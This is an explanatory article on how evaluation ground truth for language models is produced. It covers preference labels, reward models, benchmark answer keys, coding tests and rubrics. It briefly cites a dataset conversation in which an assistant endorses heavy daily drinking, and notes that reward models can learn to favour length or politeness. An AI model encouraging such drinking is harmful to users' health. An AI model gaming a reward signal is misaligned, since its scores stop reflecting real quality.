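# Ground truth for evaluating AI outputs: human preference labels and benchmark answer keys

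## What counts as ground truth for an AI output

In machine learning, the data people check a system's output against is usually called "ground truth". For a program that reads handwritten digits, it is a file listing which digit each image shows. For a language model, which writes free text in reply to almost any request, it is usually either a record of which reply people preferred or a stored list of correct answers. Developers use both kinds of data to train and compare models. So when a laboratory announces that one model or alignment method (a way of making a model behave as people intend) is better than another, the claim is only as good as the preferences or answers it is based on.

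HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data that Anthropic collected, includes a conversation about drinking, which *BPO* (2024) reprints. A user asks how much alcohol is all right per day. The assistant answers that a few drinks every day do no harm and recommends alcohol as a regular part of the diet. The user plans to drink a lot most days, and the assistant approves. Then the user writes that being drunk feels much better. Each record in the set ends with two candidates for the assistant's last reply, one marked "chosen" and one "rejected", as *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains. Suppose that one candidate here encourages the user, while the other warns that drinking for relief can be a sign of dependence and suggests talking to a doctor. An *annotator* (any person who labels or rates outputs, whether crowdworker, contractor, user or expert) reads both and picks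 the warning. That reply gets a win and the other a loss, and the share of such comparisons that a system wins is its *win rate*. The score is based on a person's choice between two texts, and the record doesn't state how much alcohol is safe.

The other item is a biology question from the MMLU test, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele, *b*, so only people with two copies develop it. If the population is in Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, what proportion carries the allele but is not expected to develop the cancer? The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400, and the stored answer is D, 38/400. Anyone can check this answer. In equilibrium, the share of people with two copies is the square of the allele's frequency, so the frequency is 1/20 and that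 of the alternative allele is 19/20. People with one of each make up 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400. To score a model, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it the question followed by "Answer:" and took whichever of the letters A to D it assigned the highest probability as its response. The model gets the point if that letter matches the stored one.

### The terms

The *reference standard* is what an evaluator compares an output against to score it. For the drinking conversation, it is a *preference label*, a record that an annotator judged one output better than another for the same prompt. For the biology question, it is an *answer key*, the stored correct answers, tests or solutions used to score outputs on a benchmark. For programming tasks, the key is often a set of tests that the submitted code has to pass. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a set scoring method, so that different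 models are scored on the same tasks in the same way. MMLU, for example, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects.

Annotators also need a *criterion*, which is the quality they are judging, such as helpfulness, harm or correctness, and *guidelines*, which are the written instructions for applying it. Some evaluators leave the criterion open. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians type in a medical question of their own, see replies from two randomly chosen models and select one of four options: prefer A, prefer B, tie, or neither. Giving a reason is optional, and clinicians who did gave reasons including accuracy, detail, clarity and up-to-date references, so two clinicians who both prefer A can be judging quite different qualities. When several people label the same item, the evaluator often combines their labels into a single *gold label*, for example by majority vote.

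The *grader* is the procedure, program or model that decides whether an output matches the answer key. *Building evals* (Albert, 2024) gives an example in which the model must state how many legs an animal has, and one line of code tests whether its output is identical to what Albert calls the "golden answer". (This is an entry in an answer key, which one person wrote in advance, and not a gold label.) For a fox that lost a leg, grew it back and then mysteriously gained an extra one, the golden answer is "5", so a model that wrote "five" would fail. Exact matching doesn't work for a request to design a workout, so Albert lists what a correct plan must contain, down to the number of repetitions for pulling exercises, and a person or another model checks the plan against the list. Such a list of separately marked requirements for one task is called a *rubric*.

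Two further terms describe the quality of a label. *Reliability* is how far repeated or independent annotations of the same item agree. *Validity* is how far a label measures what people take it to measure. If every annotator of the drinking conversation simply picked the longer reply, their labels would agree perfectly but would be poor evidence of which reply helps the user. For reliability, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing tasks so that two experts, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. The guide also describes a problem with validity. A Claude model working on a flight-booking task found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but it failed the evaluation as written. That verdict is wrong if the test was meant to measure service to the customer, though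 it may be right if the test was meant to measure adherence to the expected procedure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

Preference labels are also used to train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first collect comparisons like the one about drinking. They then fit a *reward model*, which gives any output a numerical score, so that preferred replies tend to score higher than rejected ones (usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns comparisons into scores). Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) points out that each label only ranks two replies, both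 of which may be flawed, and doesn't record why the annotator preferred one. Developers rely on many thousands of these rankings to capture what people value, but the reward model can learn to favor length or politeness instead.

A *model judge* is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) includes instructions telling a model to act as an impartial judge, work out what an ideal response would look like, compare both replies with that ideal, and finish with A or B. The judge therefore generates part of the reference standard itself.

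### Facts, rules and quality

Scoring ends in a verdict, and what would make the verdict correct differs a good deal from item to item.

The biology answer is a matter of fact. Once the question stipulates the equilibrium, 38/400 follows, even if every annotator chooses 19/400. Consulting more people helps only to catch mistakes. Most benchmark facts don't have such a short proof. MMLU also has a question about the embryological origin of the hyoid bone, which someone had to determine by examining embryos, and one about what "researchers now believe" was the main cause of the Maya decline. The correct answer to the Maya question depends on what researchers believe, so it can change when they change their minds, but it doesn't depend on what the person writing the key thinks.

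Whether a reply breaks a policy is a different kind of question, because somebody wrote the policy and could have written it differently. Some exam questions also depend on rules that people chose. One MMLU item is about how many times to try to cannulate a patient (put a tube into a vein) before handing over to a senior colleague: four, three, two or one. Evidence about pain and complications can justify a limit, but the exact number is a convention of the profession. Given that convention, an answer is right or wrong. Some rules can be applied mechanically. For example, a line of code can check whether a reply follows an instruction to respond in all lowercase.

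Deciding whether an output follows a rule can also take interpretation. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a reply to a user who had four standard drinks about three and a half hours ago and wants to know whether enough time has passed to be under the legal limit. The reply assumes that the body processes about one drink an hour, concludes that the user is very likely below the limit, lists reasons why this estimate could be wrong, and advises waiting at least another half hour. If the company running the chatbot had a rule against telling users that they are fit to drive, one reader could argue that the reply follows the rule because it only estimates blood alcohol, while another could argue that it breaks the rule because any user will take the estimate as permission. Both could understand the reply correctly and argue from the wording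 and purpose of the rule. Measuring the user's blood alcohol would not settle their disagreement, but the company could rewrite its guidelines to make the next such case clear.

Judgements of quality depend even more closely on people. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks the audience to pick the better one. Lambert sums up by saying that preferences "are what we reach for when there is no right answer." That fits the poems but is a little too strong for helpfulness. If the people who need an explanation consistently find one version easier to follow, then it is easier to follow, because people finding it so is most of what the phrase means. Their responses partly constitute the quality, so asking them is not a substitute for some better measure. But helpfulness also depends on facts that preferences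 cannot settle. A reply that gives the wrong dose is not much help, even if readers like it.

It also matters whose responses count. One request on MedArena, where clinicians pick the winning response, was for a simple framework for explaining to patients how tension headaches, migraines and cluster headaches differ. The clinician's choice is decent evidence of which framework patients would understand, but the ground truth would be the patients' own understanding.

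### A hard case: is this medical advice safe?

Annotators of health advice constantly have to use the word "safe", which looks factual. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) compares what two health sources, one English and one Spanish, tell breastfeeding mothers about alcohol. According to the English source, up to one standard drink a day is not known to harm the infant, especially if the mother waits at least two hours before nursing, while the Spanish source considers no level of alcohol in breast milk safe for a baby. The pair is labeled "contradiction". Suppose a chatbot gives a mother the English answer and an annotator has to mark it safe or unsafe.

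Part of this is a matter of fact, because the effect of one drink a day on nursing infants doesn't depend on any annotator's opinion. But the two sources may agree about that effect. "Not known to be harmful" describes the evidence, while "No level is considered safe" describes a decision about what to tell people given that evidence, so both statements can be true. The sources differ on the burden of proof, that is, whether to allow the word "safe" until someone demonstrates harm or to withhold it until someone demonstrates harmlessness. A health authority can defend the stricter rule for babies, but the data on infants don't determine which rule to use.

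People's responses also matter here, but differently than they do for the goldfish poems. The English source opens by stating that not drinking is the safest option, then warns about heavier drinking. The one-line answer drawn from it begins with "Yes" and leaves both out. The child's safety depends partly on whether a mother reads that line as permission for one careful drink or as a general all-clear, but her approval of the reply does not make it safe.

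The division into facts, rules and quality therefore fits the parts of this question better than the question as a whole. A single "unsafe" label covers all the parts at once, so two annotators can disagree on it even if they hold the same medical beliefs. Evaluators can judge the parts separately by having a doctor check the claims, writing the burden of proof into the guidelines, and finding out how users understand the wording. They can also combine the parts further. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) does this in its instructions for comparing health-chatbot answers, which require one winner "overall" on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and safety, even if one answer is only slightly better. The result is easy to count but hard to trace back to any one of those qualities.

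### Where the term comes from

Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, found the phrase "ground truth" in an 1833 poem by Henry Ellison, where it means a fundamental truth. The technical sense seems to come from military reconnaissance. CIA files from early 1964 use it for the actual conditions at places that aircraft had observed, and one of them still explains the term in a footnote. Within a few years, civilian researchers in remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, were using it for the on-site measurements they checked their images against. From there it spread to any data that people consider reliable enough to calibrate a model or an algorithm.

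Doubts about the term "ground truth" soon followed. Woodhouse quotes a 1972 NASA report in which Roger Hoffer complained that collection errors had sometimes turned "ground truth" into false data, and proposed "surface observations" instead. Woodhouse prefers "accepted reference value", a term from the international standard on measurement. It means a value that people agree to compare against, usually because the method behind it has less uncertainty than the method under test. The same standard distinguishes trueness, the absence of systematic error relative to that value, from precision, the closeness of repeated measurements to each other. These concepts are close to validity and reliability. Foody, in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, adds that researchers typically treat their reference data as perfect, which is rarely justified, and that errors in the data can make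 a system's apparent accuracy very different from its real accuracy.

Some writers avoid the difficulty by defining ground truth as whatever the labelers label, a usage that *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes. This definition is consistent, but under it a high score means only agreement with the labelers, and a separate argument is needed to show that the outputs are correct. A reader could easily overlook that need. For example, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) prints a reply about safe daily drinking under the tag "Winner", and in the reply the model attributes to the World Health Organization a limit of two to three standard drinks a day for men. The tag means that the reply beat a rival, and a reader would still have to check with the WHO whether it recommends any such limit.

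Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction, even a direct measurement, because people choose what to measure, which categories to use and whom to believe. This is hardly controversial for preference labels. It needs qualifying for the biology question, because people chose the question and wrote the key but did not choose that the answer is 38/400. The argument is strongest when applied to how data are recorded. Högberg and colleagues cite a widely used mushroom dataset whose labels, "edible" and "poisonous", come from a field guide. Whoever prepared the data grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, which is a sensible precaution for foragers, but the dataset no longer shows which species those were. A classifier that labels one of them edible is therefore marked wrong even if the mushroom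 is safe to eat.

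## How preference labels are produced

The HH-RLHF record about drinking contains a conversation, two candidate replies and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. Before the annotator could choose, someone had to find the conversation, generate the replies, hire the annotator and write the question. A different decision at any of these steps could have reversed the label or kept the record out of the dataset.

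### One label, step by step

Most developers publish little about how they collect preferences. The chip company NVIDIA is an exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made a public set of 40,476 comparisons, in enough detail to follow a single label from start to finish.

Producing a preference label starts with a prompt. Wang and colleagues took their prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and removed anything potentially unsafe. A filter like that might well have removed the drinking conversation. The source of the prompts can affect how clear the winner is. ShareGPT dates from before April 2023, when models were weaker and people may have asked them easier questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that models' answers to easy questions differ less.

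For each prompt, two of 17 models then each wrote a reply. The label is relative, so it depends on which replies are paired. A reply that only advises the drinker to be careful would probably beat one that encourages more drinking and lose to one that suggests seeing a doctor, so the same text would be "chosen" in one record and "rejected" in another. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that a model can still learn from the label even when both replies are wrong.

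NVIDIA found its annotators through Scale AI and Translated, two vendors that recruit and manage people for this work. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, and coding questions went to people with software engineering experience, who are more likely to notice a bug in an answer that reads well.

Under the guidelines, those engineers were to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. This may have changed many labels. A reward model trained only on the coding comparisons picked the right answer just 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts and guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest the attention to style as a possible reason for the low score.

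The annotators saw the conversation and both replies, and had to justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. The order of the replies can affect a choice, but here the average preference was almost exactly zero, so neither position had much of an advantage. In a live chat, speed can matter too. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too fast.

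Annotators chose one of six ratings, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), or "Neither response is valid". The scale has no zero, so an annotator who finds two responses equally good has to rate one as slightly better.

Three to five people judged each pair independently, and the developers kept the three answers that agreed most. If five annotators gave a pair +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, the developers would keep the first three, average them to 1.67 and round the result to +2. The final label would be "Response 2 is better", even though two annotators firmly preferred Response 1. The developers removed any pair for which at least one annotator answered "neither", as well as pairs on which the three closest answers differed by more than two points. On the remaining data, agreement measured by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.89.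 This figure is high partly because the developers had already removed much of the disagreement.

### From labels to scores

To train a reward model, developers usually reduce each label to a win and a loss and apply the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If reply A has the score *a* and reply B has the score *b*, then:

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This probability is the logistic function of the gap, *a* − *b*. If the scores are equal, e^0 is 1 and the probability is 1/2, or 50%. If A is ahead by 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% as scores of −20 and −21. A reply's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

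For each comparison in the training data, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual winner. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scored the winner 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scored the winner 1 point lower. The program adjusts the reward model to lower the total penalty, and over thousands of comparisons the score gaps come to reflect how often people prefer one kind of reply to another. For evaluation, developers can skip the reward model and count the wins.

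The formula uses which reply won and ignores how strongly the annotator preferred it. The annotators of HH-RLHF answered on an 8-point scale, with four strengths of preference for each reply. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discarded every comparison with the weakest strength and weighted the rest equally. Suppose ten people compare the same two replies. Four find B much better, and six lean toward A. If the six choose the weakest strength, their answers are discarded and B wins four to zero. If they choose the next strength up, A wins six to four. The four strong preferences count no more than the others, and A's 60% looks the same as it would if all ten people had been wavering.

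One reason to ignore preference strength is that people use rating scales differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better", while those from Translated's annotators cluster around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, although the prompts also differed. They still used the strengths, with a version of the penalty that gives strong preferences more weight, because that version had worked better in earlier tests.

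### Two designs from 2022

Developers already knew that annotators might not judge as they did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared the choices of annotators hired through Scale AI with the researchers' own. They matched only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, where guessing would have given 25%. Two papers from March and April 2022 took very different approaches to this problem.

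OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows users' instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It screened the applicants and gave those it hired detailed instructions. In the screening, applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels. The researchers also graded applicants' answers to delicate prompts and asked them which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognize. Those hired ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. Nine outputs make 36 pairs, so one misreading of a prompt can affect dozens of comparisons.

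The guidelines define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples, and explain how to trade them off. In the version for the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. But annotators should still prefer a much more helpful output if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task isn't in a high-stakes field, such as medical advice. An annotator of the drinking conversation would therefore have to decide whether it counts as medical advice. When the contractors labeled the training data, they were told to put helpfulness first, so a reply that complied with a harmful request could be preferred in the training data but not in the final evaluation.

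The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons, close to the 73 ± 4% agreement among researchers on an earlier summarization project. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group who took no screening test and labeled none of the training data. This group agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have produced the agreement, though it may have selected people who were better at spotting sensitive content.

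Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mainly wanted to test a training method, so they let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and started interesting conversations would also be good judges. They selected the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data and checked their writing rather than whether their labels matched other people's. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. When the researchers labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

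That figure is lower than OpenAI's, but the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI measured how often annotators agreed with each other, Anthropic measured how often researchers agreed with annotators, and the conversations were different. Anthropic's own data provides better evidence that the question put to annotators matters. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for assistance and picked the better reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Under those instructions, an annotator of the drinking conversation should pick the reply that encourages the user, and the developers have to treat that reply as the worse one. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two criteria did much worse than chance on the other.

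### Ratings or comparisons

Annotators could also score each reply separately. Developers have generally assumed that comparisons are more reliable, and Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They took 720 items from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set, each with two replies. Two of their 33 annotators, all graduate students in computer science, labeled each item. Each student labeled the same items in both formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format they rated every reply from 1 to 5. In the other they chose A, B or neither, and indicated whether the winner was a little or much better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

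Students agreed with each other about equally in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But when Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out which reply each student's ratings favored, the result matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. The preference reversed in about 12% of cases, and in the remaining 28% the student had a preference in one format and none in the other. The scale may explain some of this, since a student who gives both replies a 4 registers no preference but might still pick one when comparing them.

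The two formats also produced different hard cases. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only about 25%. They conclude that the formats may measure different things. That is plausible, but each student used each format only once, so some of the changes could be people answering differently on another day, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the format. The low overlap still undermines the practice of treating ratings and comparisons as interchangeable because their agreement statistics are similar.

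### Where labels come from now

Large developers buy many of their labels from vendors. Lambert describes a small contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer and the vendor agree on long, detailed instructions, then use the first batches to find out what the annotators have misunderstood. Developers expect to throw away more of the early batches than of later ones, and labels from week one and week five can reflect different readings of the task. Developers want annotators to compare outputs from their current model, because other models write differently, but they have to book mathematics or coding annotators weeks in advance. If the new model isn't working well in the last weeks of the contract, the annotators compare its outputs anyway.

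Visitors produce the labels on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast when the names are already visible don't count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to apply one scoring scheme consistently. Visitors decide both what to test and what counts as a better reply. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, who may want different things from a chatbot than other users do.

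Arena turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking, and the calculation corrects for some pairs of models being compared more often than others. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), an analysis of Arena's votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out votes for "both bad". It uses a scale from chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. A gap of 1 in the formula above is about 174 points on that scale.

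Leaving out "both bad" votes discards a large and changing part of voters' opinions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. It also rose among votes from the same network address, which suggests that individual people became harder to satisfy. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This stability is a good reason to prefer comparisons when labels come from different periods, and an experiment on agreement at a single time could not reveal it. But a ranking based only on wins and losses would look the same if voters came to find every model's answers unacceptable.

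Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Companies can test unreleased models on the site under code names and receive conversation data to help improve them. People disagree about how far to trust the public ranking, notably since *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) was published.

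Companies also collect labels inside their products. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two replies and asked which they prefer, and image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and record which one the user selects. Some companies train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons instead. A thumbs-up rates a single reply without comparing it to another, so it doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry formula directly, and researchers have designed separate training methods for it.

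Preference labels increasingly come from models. In UltraFeedback and Nectar, two preference datasets from 2023, GPT-4 chose between replies in place of people. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF now use no human data, and that outsiders don't know the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models. But Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models.

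Some preference labels involve no judgement of quality. In another of Lambert's goldfish examples, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that condition. The developer stores both poems under the first prompt and marks the one that follows the rule as "chosen". In mathematics, the developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, but if the stored answer is wrong, the label will be wrong too. These records have the same form as the one about drinking, but nobody has compared the two texts in them.

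## How answer keys are produced

MMLU's answer key lists D for the biology question about the cancer allele, and every model's score on that question depends on whoever chose that answer. Examiners wrote some benchmarks' keys for human candidates. For other benchmarks, developers hire scientists, doctors or accountants to write the answers, or reuse tests that programmers wrote for their own software. Even with a perfect key, a grader can still misjudge whether a model's output matches it.

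### Answers from existing exams

Exams provide ready-made questions, and examiners have usually checked the answers already. Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, takes its questions and answers from contest websites and from the wiki and forum of Art of Problem Solving, an online community. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe how some of these changed when they were copied into the benchmark. A mathematician on the team read every problem twice, checking whether anyone could solve it from the text alone and whether a grader could mark it against the stored answer.

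One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" if *x* = 3. The stored answer, 23, is right for the figure on the original exam paper, but the dataset doesn't include the figure. GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and the grader marked the reply wrong. Another 60 problems had an image in the original contest. GPT-5 pointed out that information was missing in 28 of the 61. Ballon and colleagues tried two graders, and one marked all 28 of these replies wrong while the other marked 27 wrong.

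The contests also had their own scoring rules. In one problem, contestants had to estimate how many numbers up to a million are "almost-square", meaning the product of two whole numbers of which the larger is at most a third bigger than the smaller. The exact count is 130,348. GPT-5's answer of 143,498 would have earned 18.44 points under the contest's formula, most of the marks, but it earns nothing from a grader that looks for the exact number. Another 115 problems require a proof. In the contest, people read the proofs, but the stored answers are phrases such as "Proven", which cannot be used to distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one.

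### Questions that experts write and check

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. An expert writes a question with four options and marks the correct one. Another expert in the field answers it and comments, and the writer can then revise it. A third expert answers the revised version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields test its difficulty by trying to answer it with unrestricted access to the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they got 34% right after more than half an hour per question, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The process took roughly two hours of paid time per question, and the whole dataset cost about $120,000.

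The experts who checked the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The other 35% includes both faulty questions and sound questions that an expert got wrong. To separate them, the developers read the experts' comments and found that in about a quarter of the mismatches, the expert described having made a mistake. Adding those cases, about 9% of the total, raises support for the answer key to 74%. Up to 26% of the questions collected could therefore be faulty, although some of those may be sound questions that an expert got wrong without realizing it.

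Most evaluators use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. For each of these, both experts chose the stored answer, or one did and the other clearly explained their own mistake. This is good evidence for the stored answer, but experts can choose the right option for the wrong reason or accept a flawed question. One GPQA question mentions the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but Kraus operators describe a process that changes states. The first expert to check it admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the stored answer and praised the question. The second noticed the wording error, but the question had already been through the one round of revision the procedure allowed, so the wording stayed. The stored answer was still right, and a physicist could find it by eliminating the other options.

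Later sets of very hard questions, such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, also depend on experts for their keys, but the procedures differ in how much the checkers have to do. For *FrontierScience* (2026), reviewers read each question with its answer and an explanation of the solution, and the question went into the dataset once two experts agreed. This is probably a weaker check than GPQA's, because an expert who has just read a plausible solution is less likely to find a different one. The developers also discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models got right, so they expect the benchmark to be biased against those models, even if every answer in the key is correct.

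By September 2026, the best score on GPQA Diamond was 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. That score means nine of the 198 answers were marked wrong, and the answer key could be wrong on some of those questions.

### Tests from real code changes

Programming tasks rarely have a single correct answer, since many different code changes can fix the same bug. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) therefore used tests that programmers had already written. On GitHub, a website where people develop software together, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Programmers submit fixes as pull requests, often with tests that check them, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them.

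Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each human fix, and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

One task comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test from the original fix runs `kernS` on this text and checks that the result equals 2*x/(x-1). A model receives the report and the old code, but not the test, and writes a change. The grader then applies the change and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests show whether the bug is gone. The second group, which has 51 tests in a typical task, passed both times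 and shows whether the change has broken anything else. The model gets the point only if every test in both groups passes, whether or not its code resembles the human fix. A test that doesn't run counts as failed. A change that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature therefore scores the same as no change.

This works well for `kernS` because anyone who reads the report can tell what the function should do. In another task, a user of the code-checking tool Pylint asks for diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The programmer who made this change happened to name a new function `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a model fails if it solves the problem with a differently named function. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove such tasks by searching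 the test logs for errors about missing names, but this one remained.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers examined 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and rated how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, many of them perhaps usable. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA instead dropped the ratings furthest from the others. NVIDIA's rule makes sense if a rater who disagrees with the others was probably careless, and OpenAI's makes sense if that rater probably noticed something the others missed.

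OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the 500 tasks it selected. It has also withdrawn its recommendation of a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains these problems convincingly. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. They have no reason to make the tests fair to someone who has read only the original report.

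### Rubrics

Health questions often have no single best answer, so developers can write a rubric for each one. HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, and the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion has a point value (ashyadav, 2025, *OpenAI Healthbench*), and OpenAI uses a model, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria a reply meets.

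Suppose a physician writes a rubric for grading replies to a mother who asks about drinking alcohol while breastfeeding. A reply gets 5 points for saying that not drinking is the safest option, 3 for advising her to wait at least two hours after a drink before nursing, and 2 for wording she can easily follow. Reply A is clear but mentions only the safest option, so it scores 7 out of 10. Reply B is clear but mentions only the wait, so it scores 5. A second physician could agree with the first on every fact about alcohol and on which criteria each reply meets, but swap the 5 and the 3, and B would then win 7 to 5.

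A rubric therefore combines an answer key with a preference. Whether the reply mentions the two-hour wait is nearly a matter of fact, but the points reflect somebody's view of what matters most to this user. The physician also uses judgement in choosing the criteria, so a reply gets no credit for a useful warning that the physician didn't think of. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, HealthBench's criteria cover communication quality, instruction-following and contextual understanding as well as accuracy and completeness. Adding up the points lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Averaging over conversations has a similar effect. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) warns that high average scores on HealthBench can hide unreliable behavior in emergencies.

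Physicians may disagree about what belongs in a rubric. OpenAI also reports scores on HealthBench Consensus, a subset whose criteria at least two physicians validated. In a chart from OpenAI, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scores 67.2% on HealthBench and 95.7% on the consensus subset. Some of the gap may come from criteria that reflect one physician's preferences. But the criteria that several physicians endorse could also be the easiest to meet, and the chart can't distinguish between these explanations. FrontierScience uses rubrics for its open-ended research questions. Its developers called these rubrics "newer and more imprecise" than short answers and gave the questions extra review.

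### Comparison with a professional's work

For work such as a legal memo or a slide deck, the reference standard can be what a professional produced. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. One task for accountants, used as an example in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), is to prepare a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. The professional supplies the request, any files needed, and their own finished work. Other experts then review each task an average of five times and ask for changes.

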